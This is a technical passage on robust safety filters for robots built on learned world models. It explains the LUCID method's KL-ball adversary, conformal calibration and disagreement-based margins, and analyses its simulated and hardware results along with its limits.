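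A KL ball cannot contain any distribution that puts weight on an outcome to which the model gives zero probability. Ganguly and Křetínský demonstrate this with a transition near a cliff, where the model gives a fall zero probability and predicts an average value of 57.5. The worst case in a KL ball of radius 0.25 is −3.4. If the ball instead uses a distance that measures how far probability has to move between states, the worst case at the same radius is −345, because the adversary can now put probability on the fall. An RSSM's prior never assigns exactly zero probability. DreamerV3's uniform mixture, for example, gives each category a probability of at least 0.03%, so a distribution that makes one latent variable certain to take a given category has a KL divergence of at most 8.1 nats from the prior. But a ball whose radius is smaller than that divergence still excludes the distribution.

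Caution also depends on whether the adversary has one budget for the whole run or a new one at every step. Suppose a failure requires three unlucky outcomes in a row, each with probability 0.1, so its total probability is 0.001. CVaR at level 0.1, applied to the whole run, multiplies the failure probability by ten, to 0.01, and gives a value of 0.98. Applied separately at each step, it raises the probability of each unlucky outcome from 0.1 to 1 and gives −1. Chow and colleagues describe the stepwise version as very conservative for this reason. The stepwise version also fits most easily into a safety value computed one step at a time.

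### LUCID

LUCID applies the worst case over a plausible set to a latent safety filter. (It is unrelated to Wen and colleagues' Lucid World Model.) Seo and Bajcsy reason that an RSSM's prior already represents disturbances the robot cannot observe, such as the oil on the spatula. An adversary can therefore perturb the prior instead of simulating the physical disturbance, so nobody has to specify the disturbance explicitly. The method has four parts.

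1. **A KL ball around the prior.** For each latent state and action, the adversary may replace the prior $p$ with another distribution $q$ if $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \le \epsilon_{\mathrm{KL}}$. This is the divergence that the RSSM minimised in training, with $q$ in place of the posterior.
2. **An in-distribution constraint.** Some latents are likely under the prior but correspond to nothing physically possible. A separate density model, trained on the recorded latents, gives each imagined latent a score $s$, which is high if the latent is unusual. The probability under $q$ that $s$ exceeds $\epsilon_{\mathrm{OOD}}$ must stay below a small limit.
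3. **Conformal calibration.** For each held-out trajectory, Seo and Bajcsy record the largest KL divergence from posterior to prior at any step. The radius $\epsilon_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a high quantile of these maxima. With the 1,000 trajectories and 1% miss rate of the car experiments, it is the 991st smallest. They set $\epsilon_{\mathrm{OOD}}$ in the same way.
4. **A game.** One network learns actions that raise the safety value, and another learns changes to the prior that lower it. With $\mathcal F(z,a)$ for the set defined by the first two parts, the value they approximate is

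$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a \min_{q\in\mathcal F(z,a)} \mathbb{E}_{z'\sim q}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}.$$

The disturbance network changes the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian latent, or the category scores of a discrete one, but does not change the deterministic memory. A penalty applies when it leaves the set, so the limits are soft. At run time, the filter uses this robust value and the controller trained in the game.

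The KL ball grows with the predicted noise. In one Gaussian dimension with standard deviation $\sigma$, a radius of $\epsilon$ lets the adversary shift the mean by up to $\sigma\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. A radius of 2 nats therefore allows a shift of two standard deviations, which is 2 millimetres if $\sigma$ is 1 millimetre and 2 metres if $\sigma$ is 1 metre. The ball that Cao and Bansal build from past residuals stays the same size whether the noise is low or high.

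Seo and Bajcsy prove that the robust value never exceeds the true safety value under any dynamics in the set. The proof assumes an exact solution of the game, which the trained networks only approximate. The guarantee applies to the real system only if the set contains its dynamics.

### Keeping ignorance in a separate term

The game covers outcomes that the model already represents, but it cannot make predictions reliable where there are no data. A controller trained on rollouts could still exploit an imagined escape like the car's jump to safety. Seo and Bajcsy therefore replace $\ell$ with UNISafe's augmented margin, so that a transition still counts as a failure if its disagreement score is too high. In a simulated block-pouring task, they compute the score with an ensemble of five networks.

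| Situation | Disagreement | Worst plausible outcome | Intended decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random steering in familiar open space | low | safe | accept |
| Random steering beside a familiar obstacle | low | crash | refuse because of the noise |
| Unrecorded strip that looks safe in the rollout | high | appears safe | refuse because of the ignorance |

LUCID thus has two checks for unfamiliarity, each restraining a different player in the game. The density score keeps the disturbance from producing impossible disasters, while the disagreement score keeps the controller from relying on unsupported predictions.

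Ganguly and Křetínský combine the two kinds of uncertainty instead. Their agent assigns a probability to each environment on a list, and its set of plausible dynamics grows with the entropy of those probabilities. As the agent identifies its environment, the set shrinks and it becomes less cautious. In their worked example, an agent crosses a bridge slowly until it is 98.3% sure that sprinting is safe. But the uncertainty penalty is the same for both actions at the switching point, so an agent that maximised ordinary expected reward would switch at the same confidence. The method also needs the list of environments in advance, whereas an ensemble can react to a situation nobody listed.

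### Cars with known disturbances

Seo and Bajcsy tested LUCID on two simulated cars whose true worst-case safety value they could compute. The first was car A, whose steering flips at random. The second steered correctly and travelled at 1 metre per second, but received random sideways and forward pushes of up to 0.3 metres per second. Both had to avoid a circular obstacle with a radius of 0.25 metres. The training data for each car were 4,000 trajectories of 100 steps with random actions and disturbances.

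The other filters used the same world model. The expected-value filter averages over outcomes, the worst-of-ten filter draws ten next states and uses the least safe one, and the CVaR filters learn a distribution of safety values from samples. To measure failure rates, Seo and Bajcsy used 1,000 action sequences, half of which would fail under the worst disturbance.

| Filter | Flips: safe states refused | Flips: unsafe states accepted | Flips: failure rate | Pushes: safe states refused | Pushes: unsafe states accepted | Pushes: failure rate |
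|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.006 | 0.130 | 0.114 | 0.000 | 0.337 | 0.218 |
| Worst of ten | 0.057 | 0.026 | 0.061 | 0.162 | 0.017 | 0.034 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 0.017 | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.028 | 0.087 | 0.084 |
| CVaR, worst 50% | 0.007 | 0.163 | 0.057 | 0.005 | 0.175 | 0.197 |
| LUCID | 0.037 | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.023 | 0.066 | 0.021 |

LUCID had two thirds fewer failures than averaging with the flips and nine tenths fewer with the pushes, but it rejected a few more safe states. For car A, the robust action is to drive straight, because the random flip reverses the turn rate, which has no effect when that rate is zero.

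Sampling ten outcomes classified car A's states about as well as LUCID did. If each flip is a fair coin toss, ten samples miss the harmful direction only once in 1,024 attempts. But if a failure has probability 0.1, as in the worked example, ten samples would miss it 35% of the time. Pushes vary continuously in two directions, so ten samples rarely include one close to the worst push. LUCID searches for the worst push by following the gradient of the safety value.

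The CVaR results are weaker evidence about CVaR itself than they seem. An exactly computed CVaR is never higher than the expected value, so it should never accept an unsafe state that averaging refuses. But with the flips, the filter at the 50% level accepted more unsafe states than the expected-value filter. For a fair coin toss, the worst half of the outcomes is the bad outcome, so every level up to 50% should have given the same answer. The differences must come from the learned approximations. One likely source is the Gaussian latent, which may blur two separate outcomes into one broad distribution.

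Seo and Bajcsy also removed or changed parts of the plausible set. The scores are balanced accuracies, where 0.5 is chance.

| Plausible set | Flips | Pushes |
|---|---|---|
| LUCID | 0.958 | 0.956 |
| No in-distribution constraint | 0.809 | 0.621 |
| Half the calibrated KL radius | 0.927 | 0.864 |
| Twice the calibrated KL radius | 0.926 | 0.630 |
| Ordinary distance instead of KL | 0.605 | 0.875 |

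The size of the set matters a great deal for the pushes. At half the radius, the filter accepted 27% of unsafe states, and at twice the radius it rejected 73% of safe ones. In another test, with car A, the disturbance network learned to help the controller instead of opposing it. The resulting safety value closely matched that of a car without flips, with a balanced accuracy of 0.966. The calibrated set therefore seems to span the real outcomes, both helpful and harmful, at least when the data cover them thoroughly.

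### Block pouring and fried eggs

In the block-pouring task, a simulated arm tilts one block so that another slides off it onto a third. The sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness vary between runs, and the robot cannot observe them. The task controllers were a DreamerV3 agent and a diffusion policy, which learns by imitating successful runs. Seo and Bajcsy ran each combination of controller and filter 2,000 times.

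| Controller and filter | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, no filter | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| DreamerV3, expected value | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| DreamerV3, LUCID | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Diffusion policy, no filter | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Diffusion policy, expected value | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Diffusion policy, LUCID | 0.63 | 0.24 |

Without the in-distribution constraint, neither controller ever succeeded, because the adversary could always imagine the block falling.

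LUCID was less helpful for actions that had worked before. When the researchers replayed 100 successful human-controlled runs under 20 physical settings, LUCID cut the failure rate from 0.47 to 0.11. But the success rate rose only from 0.33 to 0.34, so most of the prevented failures became runs that timed out.

Some of this caution may come from how LUCID treats hidden properties. Friction stays fixed throughout a run, but the adversary may perturb each step independently. An imagined block can therefore be slippery at one step and sticky at the next, although no real block behaves that way.

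The hardware test used the fried-egg task with a spatula that was bare, covered in Scotch tape, or covered in heavy-duty tape. Seo and Bajcsy replayed 20 successful and 30 failed runs on each surface. In the hardware filtering experiments, LUCID reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

They also used LUCID to choose actions without a safety filter. A pretrained robot controller generated eight sequences of 16 actions, the world model predicted a pessimistic outcome for each, and the robot carried out the sequence whose pessimistic outcome was best. The success rate rose from 35% with the controller alone to 70%, whereas choosing by ordinary predicted outcomes brought no improvement. With 20 trials per method, the standard error of the 35-point gain is about 15 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

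### Does the prior's spread represent physical disturbance?

LUCID's premise is only partly right. Becker and Neumann found that RSSM training can inflate the transition noise, and scarce data can make the prior too narrow or too wide. An adversary confined to a ball around the prior inherits these errors.

Seo and Bajcsy repeated their block-pouring experiment with fixed mass, friction and bounciness, so the remaining uncertainty came from limited observation and errors in the model. With the DreamerV3 controller, the failure rate was 0.56 without a filter, 0.39 with the expected-value filter and 0.18 with LUCID. LUCID's advantage over the expected-value filter was 21 percentage points, compared with 35 when the physical properties varied. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the researchers retrained the models and controllers for this version, but much of the benefit evidently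 did not depend on physical disturbances.

This is good for safety, because a hidden block angle can cause a failure just as unknown friction can. But if some of the spread comes from the RSSM's inference scheme, the adversary will prepare the robot for events that never happen.

### What calibration repairs

Calibration compares the prior with what the encoder infers from real observations, so it can partly correct a prior whose width is wrong by the same factor everywhere. In an example with a single Gaussian latent coordinate, real outcomes scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of 1, and the encoder measures each outcome with a standard deviation of 0.1. The radius has to cover outcomes up to 3 units from the prediction. The table shows how far the adversary can then shift the mean.

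| Prior's standard deviation | Calibrated radius (nats) | Largest shift after calibration | Largest shift at a fixed radius of 6.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (too narrow) | 19.1 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 1 (correct) | 6.3 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 2 (inflated) | 3.6 | 5.4 | 7.1 |

Calibration almost fully repairs the narrow prior in this example, and removes about half of the excess caused by the inflated one.

LUCID uses one radius everywhere, so calibration cannot correct errors that vary from place to place. UNISafe's single threshold has the same problem. Suppose the prior is too narrow on one floor and correct on another, and both floors are common in the calibration data. The radius has to be 19.1 nats to cover the first floor. On the second, the adversary can then shift the mean by 6.2 units instead of 3.6, and the filter rejects safe actions.

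Rare events cause a similar problem. For example, DreamerV3's predictions hardly reflected the one-in-a-thousand teleports in the Atari benchmark STORI. About 9.5% of 100-step runs would contain a teleport. If the permitted miss rate were 1%, the radius would have to cover the teleport, which would give the adversary that much freedom in every state. Calibration could leave the teleport out at a miss rate of 10%, but then the filter might not protect against it.

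Better calibration data would not completely solve this. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that exact guarantees for each input, rather than on average, are impossible without assumptions about the data. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes the underlying result that, for continuous inputs, a method that gave such guarantees for any distribution would have to output trivial prediction sets.

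The number of calibration trajectories also limits the guarantee. The egg experiment had 50, so the lowest miss rate it could guarantee was about 2%. The 1% rate used for the cars requires at least 99. The adversary also steers rollouts away from ordinary behaviour, which Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge may weaken a guarantee calibrated on ordinary runs. They note that the adversary cannot recover outcomes that the world model never learned to represent.

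No experiment, including those in the appendices, varies noise and data coverage together. The car models learned from 400,000 random transitions. The ablations changed the plausible set but not the amount of data, and none removed the disagreement term from the margin. We therefore don't know whether LUCID would still tell dangerous randomness from missing data if, for example, one part of car A's arena had thousands of recorded flips and another had only four.
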